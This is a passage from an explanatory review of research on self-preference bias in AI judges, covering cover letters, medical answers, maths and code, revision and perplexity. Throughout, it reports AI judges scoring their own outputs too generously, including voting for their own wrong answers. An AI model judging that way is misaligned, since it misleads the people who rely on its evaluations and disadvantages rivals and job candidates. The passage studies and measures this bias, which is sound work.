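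For some questions, the researchers could have checked quality directly. One question was how many times the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". GPT-4 gave the right answer, three, and the other nine models gave answers from four to eight. A judge that reliably picked the best answer would choose GPT-4's, but a judge that had counted four would more likely choose an answer of four. With enough questions like this, the researchers could tell whether judges prefer correct answers or only answers they agree with.

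The Elo ratings that St. Amand and colleagues used give better evidence that models claim stronger models' text as their own, because the ratings come from people's votes and not from the judges. Votes measure what people like, which is not the same as ability, but the result no longer depends on an impression that two lists look similar.

### Dividing up the AI–AI bias data

Żatuchin applied the additive model to the 21,828 valid choices that Laurito and colleagues' five models made between model and human texts.

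| Items | Average share with the same model as judge | Average share with another model as judge | Own-model premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three together | – | – | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

Żatuchin tested the combined figure by reassigning the judges to the generators in all 120 possible ways, so that a judge's "own" texts usually came from another model. In 17 of these assignments (14%), the premium was at least as large as the real one. Only 4 of the 15 sets of texts did best with the model that had written them, and 3 would be expected by chance.

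Differences between the generators were about ten times as large. Within each kind of item, the most and least appealing generators were 0.18 to 0.26 apart. The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, and GPT-3.5's in 55% to 76%. This is consistent with judges preferring text from stronger models, but two models from one company are weak evidence for it.

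The data can't rule out a small premium. Żatuchin estimates that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 0.034, so it could easily have missed a real premium of 0.02. More comparisons per model would hardly have helped, because most of the noise comes from how a particular judge reacts to a particular generator. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, for example, three runs of the same test gave shares of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70. Treating every choice as independent ignores this noise and makes the combined premium look highly significant, at 3.9 standard errors from zero. Adding models would help, and eight models with 200 choices per combination would be about as informative as five models with 3,000.

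Position bias badly distorts individual results. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of the items when judging its own product descriptions, against 26% when judging other models'. This made it appear to disfavour its own text by 19.5 points. On the items where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own by 2 points. The distortion went the other way for Mixtral, whose apparent 12-point preference for its own descriptions almost vanished on such items. Żatuchin finds that, on average, position mattered equally for models' own text and other text, but the average comes from only four sets of texts, two of which had large differences in opposite directions.

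Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI models describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to that business. If models have the same preferences, a company can write one text that suits them all, but if each prefers its own style, a text that suits one model will do worse with the others. The counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The same method gives a very different result for an experiment on question answering. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 questions with two conflicting passages, one found by a search and one written by one of the four models. They measured how strongly each model favoured the model-written passage. From their results, Żatuchin calculates an own-model premium of +0.148. The p-value is 0.042, the lowest possible with four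 models, since they can be reassigned in only 24 ways.

Much of this premium also appears when a model reads a passage by the other model from the same developer. The average lean was 0.595 for a model's own passages, 0.555 for the other model's and 0.393 for the rest. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges that never scored their own output favored output from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

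The other complication is that a passage written by a model repeats claims the model would also make, so the model may choose it for its content rather than its style. Product descriptions avoid this problem because the models and the sellers described the same features. Both results can therefore be right, with models favouring text that agrees with them but showing little extra preference for their own way of describing a product.

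### Cover letters by eleven models

Models do not necessarily prefer the writing of the strongest models. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* tested this with cover letters for ten advertised jobs. Eleven models each wrote a letter for each of 50 candidates per job, and nine of them then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The judges saw the CV alone, the letter alone or both. Because every model wrote for the same candidates, differences between candidates could not explain why some models' letters scored higher than others.

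When the judges saw only the letter, they rated Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters an average of 0.45 points above the typical writer's. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored almost the same, at +0.44. Its successor, GPT-5 mini, scored −0.12. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored lowest, at −0.53.

The order changed once the judges could also see the CV, which is better evidence about the applicant than the letter. GPT-5 mini rose to tie with Gemini 3.5 Flash for first place at +0.12, while GPT-4o mini fell to −0.05. The judges also agreed much less about the writers. The average rank correlation between two judges' orderings of the letters fell from 0.63 with the letter alone to 0.27 with the CV, though they agreed almost perfectly about the candidates in both cases (0.91 to 0.92).

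The researchers measured 19 features of the letters to find out which ones the judges favored. The most important by far was how closely the letter matched the job advertisement in meaning, followed by readability. GPT-4o mini's letters were notably close to the advertisement, but as a judge it gave this closeness less weight than any of the other eight models did. Its letters did well because the other models favored this closeness, and they beat those of a newer model that relied less on it.

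The two models that ran on a laptop came last or nearly last throughout. Both have about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the result fits a rough ranking by strength. DeepSeek-R1-8B's letters averaged 288 words, although the prompt asked for 350 to 400, and the judges favoured longer letters. Missing the requested length is a weakness in the model, even though it has nothing to do with the candidate. Among the larger models, the results give little reason to expect the most capable one to win.

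The study also reports that some judges favoured their own letters when they saw the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters +0.22, GPT-5 mini +0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash +0.14. The average judge gave letters from the same three models +0.10, +0.12 and +0.12, so most of the apparent self-preference in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash is a preference that other judges shared.

These differences are small on a ten-point scale but can still affect who gets an interview. In the worst combination, the 25 best candidates for a job used Llama 3.1 8B to write their letters and the other 25 used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the better candidates lost their place in the top half because of which model wrote their letter, in addition to about two who lost it through ordinary variation in scores.

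### Eight current models on medical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* has the most complete table for recent models. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had submitted to a medical search service, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst without seeing the authors' names. Each judge's ranks show how it placed its own answers and how the other seven placed them:

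| Model | Average rank from the other seven judges | Average rank from itself | Share of rivals it placed below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 30.2% |
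| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 18.8% |

(The study reports the last column. A model that places itself above a share p of its seven rivals has an average rank of 1 + 7(1 − p), and adding the study's measure of bias gives the rank from the other judges.)

The last column is similar to the 2024 result. Opus 5 nearly always preferred its own answer, and the two Qwen models usually preferred another model's. But every judge, including both Qwens, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. Because each judge assigns the same eight ranks, this average is the own-model premium from the additive model, measured in places. The models' average ranks from the other judges run from 2.0 to 7.0, a range about four times as large as the premium.

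The models thus share an order of preference but also prefer their own text. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how misleading the last column can be. It ranked itself above nearly 90% of its rivals, while the other judges put it in the middle. The study's overall ranking, which includes each model's vote for itself, puts Sol fourth. Without those votes, it drops behind Claude Sonnet 5.

The order again follows capability only loosely. The researchers chose a higher-capability and a mid-tier model from each developer, and the mid-tier model did better in two of the four pairs. Terra beat Sol, and Gemini 3.7 Flash beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. An answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher, even after the researchers allowed for who wrote it. Their physicians have not finished checking the answers, so the ranking reflects which answers the models prefer, but not yet which are medically best.

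The order also changed with the task. In a second test, the eight models played a doctor talking to a simulated patient. The judges ranked Qwen 3.5 122B first when they saw the first two turns of the conversation and last when they saw all eight, so their preferences did not follow a fixed idea of the "strongest model".

The premium of 1.22 places doesn't necessarily contradict Żatuchin's finding of almost none, because the medical experiment used models that are two years newer and had judges compare model answers with one another instead of with human text. Medical answers also make claims that a judge can agree or disagree with, like the passages in the question-answering experiment. A judge that would recommend a certain drug will probably give a higher rank to an answer that recommends it, and its own answer usually does.

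Two smaller comparisons from 2026 differ on whether judges favor their own model family. *Re-Search* (2026) had three judges score models that played a questioning game based on research papers. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, each rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. The Qwen judge still ranked its own family last, so its bias was too small to change the result. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for answers by three generators, then subtracted the opinion of each generator that the other judges shared. The remaining own-family preference was at most 0.035 standard deviations for any family, no more than chance would produce.

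### Whether people would give the same order

If models agree because they learned from similar human ratings, they should rank models much as people do. This can be checked against votes from Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 of these contests between nine models and compared the resulting rankings with the voters'.

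Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered only two differently from the voters. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each reversed six, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, compared with about 18 for a random order. Four of the five judges therefore came reasonably close to the human order, as the conjecture predicts. The two judges that best matched the voters were both small, cheap models, so a more capable judge does not necessarily match human preferences better.

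Luna, an OpenAI model, disagreed with the voters partly because it strongly preferred Anthropic's models. It showed no particular preference for OpenAI's. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own developers' models more than voters did, while Haiku rated Anthropic's models lower than voters did. Because there were only nine models to rank, Han and Kim could not rule out random error as the cause of the differences between the rankings, but these preferences among developers suggest that the errors were not all random.

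Arena (2026) reports that, in its own analysis, model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This figure could reflect self-preference, a taste that models share, or both, as could Zheng and colleagues' early comparison with people. Han and Kim's summary of Arena's analysis suggests that both play a part. Most of the twelve judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models, but the judges also agreed with one another far more often than with the voters. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

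One vote from one person is a noisy standard, so some of that disagreement comes from noise in the votes. But noise should not push several judges in the same direction for the same developers, and all five of Han and Kim's judges rated the models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. Similar human ratings can explain why models mostly agree with people, but not why several models disagree with people in the same way.

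## Separating self-preference from answer quality and judging errors

Comparisons with other judges and human voters can show whether a model's preference for its own answers is unusual, but not whether those answers are better. For some questions, a program can check which answer is right. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's own answer is better and harmful when the other answer is better. The same judge can show both kinds of self-preference on different questions.

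### Mathematics, facts and code

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 MMLU questions, and short programming problems with automatic tests. Judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers also counted a tie when a judge picked different answers in the two orders.

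The useful pairs are those in which exactly one answer is right. Models that solved more problems judged these pairs better, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for code. They also chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5 72B or Llama 3.3 70B chose its own maths answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5 14B. For the two larger models, the figure was 81% to 89% on MMLU and code.

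But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73.5% of the time on MMLU. The 3B model of the same family did so 57.5% and 53.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to choose their own answer when it is wrong.

The 97% and the 86% don't conflict, because they have different denominators. Suppose a model and its rival disagree on 100 problems, and the model is right on 95 of them. If it always picks its own answer, 95% of those choices are legitimate, but it also picks its own answer in all five cases where it is wrong. A strong model can therefore have a very high legitimate share without any skill at judging.

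The 86% is also less reliable than it looks, because it is an unweighted average over the seven rivals. The figure was 100% against each of five weaker models, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Weak models rarely solve a maths problem that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong, so each 100% may be based on only a few problems. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the experiment, they got 54% for the same judge, based on 20 wrong answers. They averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its final votes, which may explain some of the difference.

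The rates of harmful choices probably come from verdicts without ties, so a judge that can declare a tie would back its own mistakes less often. Without that explanation, two results for Qwen2.5 3B are hard to reconcile. It chose its own maths answer over GPT-4o's in only 1.2% of all comparisons (6 out of 500), but in the table of harmful choices it did so in 36% of the cases where only GPT-4o was right. Both figures can be correct only if there were at most about 17 such cases, and a model that small must have failed far more problems that GPT-4o solved.

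The rate of harmful self-preference does not depend only on a model's strength. On maths, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 34% of the time, well below the rate for the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B. Differences between model families were about as large as differences between sizes.

### Turning votes into a measure of bias

Roytburg and colleagues put legitimate and harmful self-preference into one formula. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Let LSP be the judge's average preference for its own answer in those pairs, and ILSP its average preference for its own answer in the pairs where that answer is worse. (The preference is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.) Bias is the judge's overall preference for its own answers minus the share that deserve it, which works out as

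bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The part with ILSP is the credit the judge gives to its own worse answers, and the part with LSP is the credit it doesn't give to its own better ones.

If a judge has Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.4 and LSP = 0.9, it gives itself 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in undeserved credit and withholds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 in deserved credit, so its bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. Calculating the bias directly gives the same result. The judge votes for itself at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 and deserves 0.60, a difference of 0.10.

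If the same judge wrote the better answer in 80% of pairs, both parts would be 0.08 and the bias would be zero. The judge would still vote for its own answer in 40% of the pairs where that answer was worse. A judge can therefore have zero bias and a lot of harmful self-preference, which is why Roytburg and colleagues focus on ILSP.

But a judge can have a high ILSP without favouring itself. A judge that guesses at random has no preference, yet its ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 − Acc. Such a judge would seem to overrate itself by 0.30 if it is a weak model that writes the better answer in 20% of pairs, and to underrate itself by 0.30 if it is a strong model that writes the better answer in 80% of pairs.

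### Comparing a judge's own mistakes with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues object that earlier studies measured harmful self-preference on exactly the questions that the judge got wrong. A model that couldn't solve a question often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one either, so it may choose its own wrong answer by mistake rather than out of self-preference.

Their remedy is to replace the judge's answer with another model's and see whether the vote changes:

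1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer from some other model.
2. Find a third model whose answer to the same question is also worse than that reference.
3. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own bad answer over the reference.
4. Record the probability that it votes for the third model's bad answer over the same reference.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 3.

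If the judge is only making mistakes, it should choose the two bad answers about equally often. If it chooses its own more often, the difference is self-preference in a stricter sense.

The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier experiments with 37,448 comparisons in all. These included the one by Chen and colleagues, the original summary experiment, and Mahbub and Feng's test with altered wording. For tasks without a checkable answer, other models decided which response was worse. These are some of the results, with the fourth column worked out by subtraction:

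| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |

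The baseline reveals a difference between the two smaller judges, which had looked about equally biased on AlpacaEval. Qwen2.5 7B voted for bad answers almost regardless of which model wrote them, while Gemma 2 9B was twice as likely to vote for a bad answer when it was its own.

The surplus was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, and zero or negative in 21. On MMLU, it still grew with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 2.8 points for the 3B model through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 points for the 72B model. Chen and colleagues were therefore probably right that larger models favour their own mistakes more, at least on factual questions, though by much less than the raw votes suggest.

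The paper's best-known number is 89.6%. The abstract seems to say that this is the share of all self-preference covered by the significant cases, while the introduction says it is the share that confusion accounts for. The results support the introduction. For each combination, the researchers calculated the percentage drop from the raw rate to the surplus, and these drops average 89.6% if one leaves out the four combinations from the news summaries. The conclusion also says that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the baseline.

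Even when read correctly, the 89.6% figure exaggerates the effect of the correction. If a judge guesses at random, it votes for its own wrong answers half the time. Correcting for the baseline reduces this 50% to zero, a 100% drop, but few people would have called all of that 50% bias. The surplus in percentage points is more informative, and it is still large for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Whether the baseline removes real bias

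The subtraction could also remove some of what it is meant to measure. Suppose a judge model answers 12 to a problem whose correct answer is 15. It will vote for its own 12 and also for another model's 12, so the surplus is zero. By Roytburg and colleagues' definition, this judge has no self-preference, because it would vote for any model's answer with the same mistake. But on a leaderboard it still gives itself undeserved points, and the only rivals that benefit are those that share its errors.

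When a judge mistakenly prefers its own wrong answer, whether to call that bias depends on the purpose. Someone studying whether models recognise themselves should subtract these errors, but someone who wants a fair ranking should count them, because they harm a rival with the right answer as much as deliberate self-preference would.

The reverse problem arises when the two wrong answers differ. If the judge said 12 and the third model said 9, the judge may prefer its own answer only because it still rates 12 as correct, and this agreement would be mistaken for self-preference in the surplus. The researchers checked this by keeping only third models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over maths, MMLU and code, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B still favoured their own version by about 13, 12 and 8 points respectively, so something about the explanation, as well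 as the answer, affected their judgments. The other eight judges had a surplus of zero or below in this check.

A judge that favours other models from its own family would also weaken the test, since a vote for a bad answer from one of those models lowers the surplus. The researchers report that the results hardly changed when they excluded third models from the judge's family.

A harder problem is that two answers can both be worse than the reference and still differ greatly in quality. Judges and their substitutes had similar success rates overall (a correlation of 0.85), but the match is poor in some cases. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries of XSUM articles 47% of the time and for the substitutes' inferior summaries 70% of the time. The substitutes (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B) are all newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even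 when they lost to the reference. The negative surplus is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had no self-preference in the summary experiment.

Some of the null results may also come from a lack of data, so they don't show that the models have no bias. Strong models make few mistakes, which leaves few cases to test. For example, Qwen2.5 7B had a surplus of 9.4 points on maths, but with 29 wrong answers this just missed significance (p = 0.051).

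As further support, Roytburg and colleagues report that judges were about as uncertain when voting on their own wrong answers as when voting on others'. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a vote with probability p is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge prefers. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer with probability 0.9 and another model's wrong answer with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 in both cases. Entropies can therefore be similar even when self-preference is very strong.

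### Answers of equal quality

For most questions people ask chatbots, no program can check the answer. One alternative is to use pairs of answers that are about equally good, so that quality can't explain the judge's choice. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

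Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they took pairs of equally good answers by two other models, named one the target, and recorded how often the judge chose the target both times. The bias is the first rate minus the baseline.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. The biases ranged from +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

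Yang and colleagues also tested whether the judges could recognize the better answer, using 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher. Seven of the 20 models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, including four that did hardly better than chance. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of almost zero, but only because it nearly always changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Of the 13 judges that reached 80%, six had a bias above +0.08, four were below −0.08 and three were in between. Models with higher-scoring answers were not consistently more or less biased.

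The baseline, as the researchers define it, can't remove a judge's general preferences in style, although they say it does. Every pair of other models enters the baseline twice, with each model as the target once. Whenever the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of these two entries counts. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. It corrects for position bias, but if all judges like LongCat's style, LongCat will seem to favour itself. Likewise, Claude's negative score may mean that judges in general find Claude's answers less appealing than GPT-5 and Gemini find them. Comparing how all 20 judges voted on LongCat's or Claude's answers would settle this.

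The answers in a pair may also differ in quality by more than the threshold allows. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. This agreement is respectable because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, but some paired answers may still differ in quality.

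Researchers don't need equal pairs if they hold the answer fixed and change the judge, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did with its medical answers. A model and the outside judges rank the same text, so its quality can't explain the gap between their rankings. The two GPT judges had the largest gaps, while Claude Opus 5, whose answers ranked highest overall, had only the fourth largest, at 0.97 places. The paper takes this as a sign that the bias is a property of the judge and doesn't follow from the quality of its answers. But Opus had little room for a larger gap, because the outside judges already ranked it 2.0 on average and no judge can rank itself above first place.

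The order of the most biased medical judges changed when they gave scores from 0 to 5 instead of ranks. Half a point means more from a strict judge than from a generous one, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* relies mainly on ranks.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges in several languages, measures how much more often each judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The comparison with people controls for answer quality, and the comparison with unrelated judges controls for tastes that models share. Most combinations of judge, generator and criterion still showed a preference for the related model.

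### Scoring one dimension at a time

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge choose between the two answers on each of the five dimensions instead of picking an overall winner. The answer chosen on at least three dimensions wins. Judging qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately is meant to make it harder for a general preference for one answer to decide every dimension.

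The researchers tested the method on four models that strongly favoured their own answers (LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Gemma 3). The bias fell by an average of 31.5%, and the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones about as well as before. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. They did not test judges that favour other models' answers, so it is unclear whether the method makes judges fairer in general or only makes them choose their own answers less often.

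### Accepting corrections

Harmful self-preference might also occur in revision, if a model rejects good corrections because it wrote the draft. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with simple instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke one of the instructions, and the researchers found a small edit that fixed the problem without breaking any others. They then asked both that model and a model from another family whether to accept the edit. The first model answered in the same conversation where it had written the draft, so it didn't need to recognise its own text. The other model answered in a new conversation.

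Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, and outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study found no evidence that models reject good edits more often when the draft is their own. The sample had 85 drafts by four mid-range models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B), and Guey and Bougault say the study could have missed effects of up to about 13 points.

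The choice of outside models is a bigger weakness. All four author models rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, but the outside models' rates ranged from 9% for GPT-4o mini's drafts to 44% for Llama's. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how readily the outside model rejects edits. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model family judge each draft. Showing the draft to the same model in a new conversation would be cleaner still, because the only difference would be that the model no longer had the conversation in which it wrote the draft.

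When authors rejected a good edit, they nearly always named a flaw in it. One edit, for example, added a required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme. Only one of 39 rejections was based on preferring the original. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but some of these objections are reasonable, because the program checks only the listed rules and not whether the poem still works.

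The result is consistent with the others if self-preference increases when a judgment depends more on opinion. Judging whether a text is all in capitals takes very little opinion. Guey and Bougault did not test edits to style or argument, where a model might favor its own draft more.

### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

In most of these experiments, the judge gave its verdict immediately, as a single letter or number. Researchers disagree about whether letting it reason first helps.

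Chen and colleagues found that it does. They compared five judges in three conditions: a bare verdict, a verdict after a short step-by-step explanation, and a verdict by a related model trained to reason at length. On maths, the short explanations averaged 100 to 240 tokens (words or parts of words) and the long ones 800 to 1,500. These are the five judges' average rates of choosing their own answer when only the rival's was right:

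| Task | Bare verdict | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Code | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The rate fell with short reasoning in all 15 combinations of judge and task. The figures for long reasoning are harder to interpret because the reasoning models also wrote their own answers and got different questions wrong, so the judge, the answers and the questions all changed at once.

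Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with short reasoning and got a much less consistent result. The judges voted for their own wrong answers less often in only 7 of the 15 combinations, and on MMLU four of the five judges voted for them more often. The researchers conclude that the evidence for reasoning as a remedy is limited.

Their own baseline gives a somewhat better picture. Reasoning lowered the surplus for the judge's own wrong answers in 11 of the 15 combinations. The average surplus fell from 12.8 to 2.7 points on MMLU and from 4.8 to 2.1 on code, but rose from 2.1 to 8.5 on maths, mainly because of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. So with reasoning, the judges voted for wrong answers more often on MMLU but favoured their own less. The comparison is rough because the tests with reasoning used far more wrong answers (887 versus 145 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU) and therefore different questions.

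On open-ended questions, Yang and colleagues found that asking the four judges that favoured their own answers to explain themselves before choosing did not help, and sometimes raised the bias slightly. Having the judges compare answers one dimension at a time lowered the bias for all four.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Reasoning can make a judge better at finding the right answer, so it votes less often for wrong answers, including its own. Chen and colleagues' measure counts that as less self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues' baseline does not. When two answers are equally good, as in Yang and colleagues' test, the judge has no error to find, and reasoning may only produce arguments for the answer it already liked. Reasoning is therefore most likely to help on questions the judge can answer itself. Even there, the evidence comes from models released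 in 2024 and early 2025, and it doesn't show how today's much stronger reasoning models treat their own mistakes.

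## The effects of familiar wording, shared training and author labels

An AI judge can prefer its own text even when neither quality nor judging errors explain the choice. Researchers have proposed three causes besides the judge recognising its own writing. If familiar wording is the cause, a judge should favour any text it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and rewording the text should weaken the preference. If shared training is the cause, a judge should also favour text by related models, such as those from the same developer or those trained on its output, and the preference should be strongest for the most closely related models. If author labels are the cause, the same text should get different scores under different names, and the preference should disappear when no name is given.

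A preference can have more than one cause. Models trained on the same data tend to write alike, so a model's preference for text from related models may partly be a preference for familiar wording.

### Familiar wording

Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity. If a language model gave the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity of that text is

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

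Suppose a model gives the words of a three-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If every word had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly writes words to which it gives a high probability.

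Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour their own text because of its low perplexity. They used 33,000 conversations from Arena, each with two models' answers and one person's vote. Eight of the models acted as judges, and the researchers measured how often each agreed with the voter. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when the voter preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% when the voter preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias of any judge.

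Noisy votes could produce a difference that large. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If its answer was better in 97% of them and one vote in ten went to the worse answer, GPT-4 would still get 88% of the votes, but most of the votes against it would be mistakes. A perfect judge would disagree with those votes, so its measured bias would be 0.78 even if it had no self-preference.

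The perplexity test doesn't depend on this measure. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the voters chose each answer. The test covered only six small open models because the researchers couldn't obtain probabilities from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the voters did. When the difference in perplexity was similar, these four also chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, didn't fit this pattern.

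The familiarity explanation predicts this, but the evidence comes from weak models released in 2023. Wataoka and colleagues also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which again favoured predictable text more than people did. The dataset had no answers by those models, so it couldn't show whether they treated their own text differently. Length may also contribute, because many judges like long answers and long answers may have lower perplexity. Later words in an answer are easier to predict because the model has more context.

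Perplexity explains only part of a judge's choices between answers in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between judges' preferences and the difference in log perplexity, so that difference accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, judges chose an English answer more often if the other answer was in Chinese than if it was also in English.

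### Rewriting the answers

Changing the wording is a better test than correlation, but researchers then need a way to separate bias from quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), which they called the gold judgment, as a stand-in for true quality. They assume that a judge chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the answer's lead in quality, b is the judge's bias and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose it with probability σ(δ). Their bias score is the average difference between these two probabilities across all the questions.

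Whether a model appears to favour its own answers can depend on which judges it is compared with. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, which suggests that Qwen slightly favours itself. But outside models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that measure Qwen underrated them.

The gold judgments are only a rough guide to what people think. On 100 pairs of answers by a large and a small Llama model, they agreed with human raters 74% of the time. Always choosing the large model's answer would have agreed with the raters 63% of the time.

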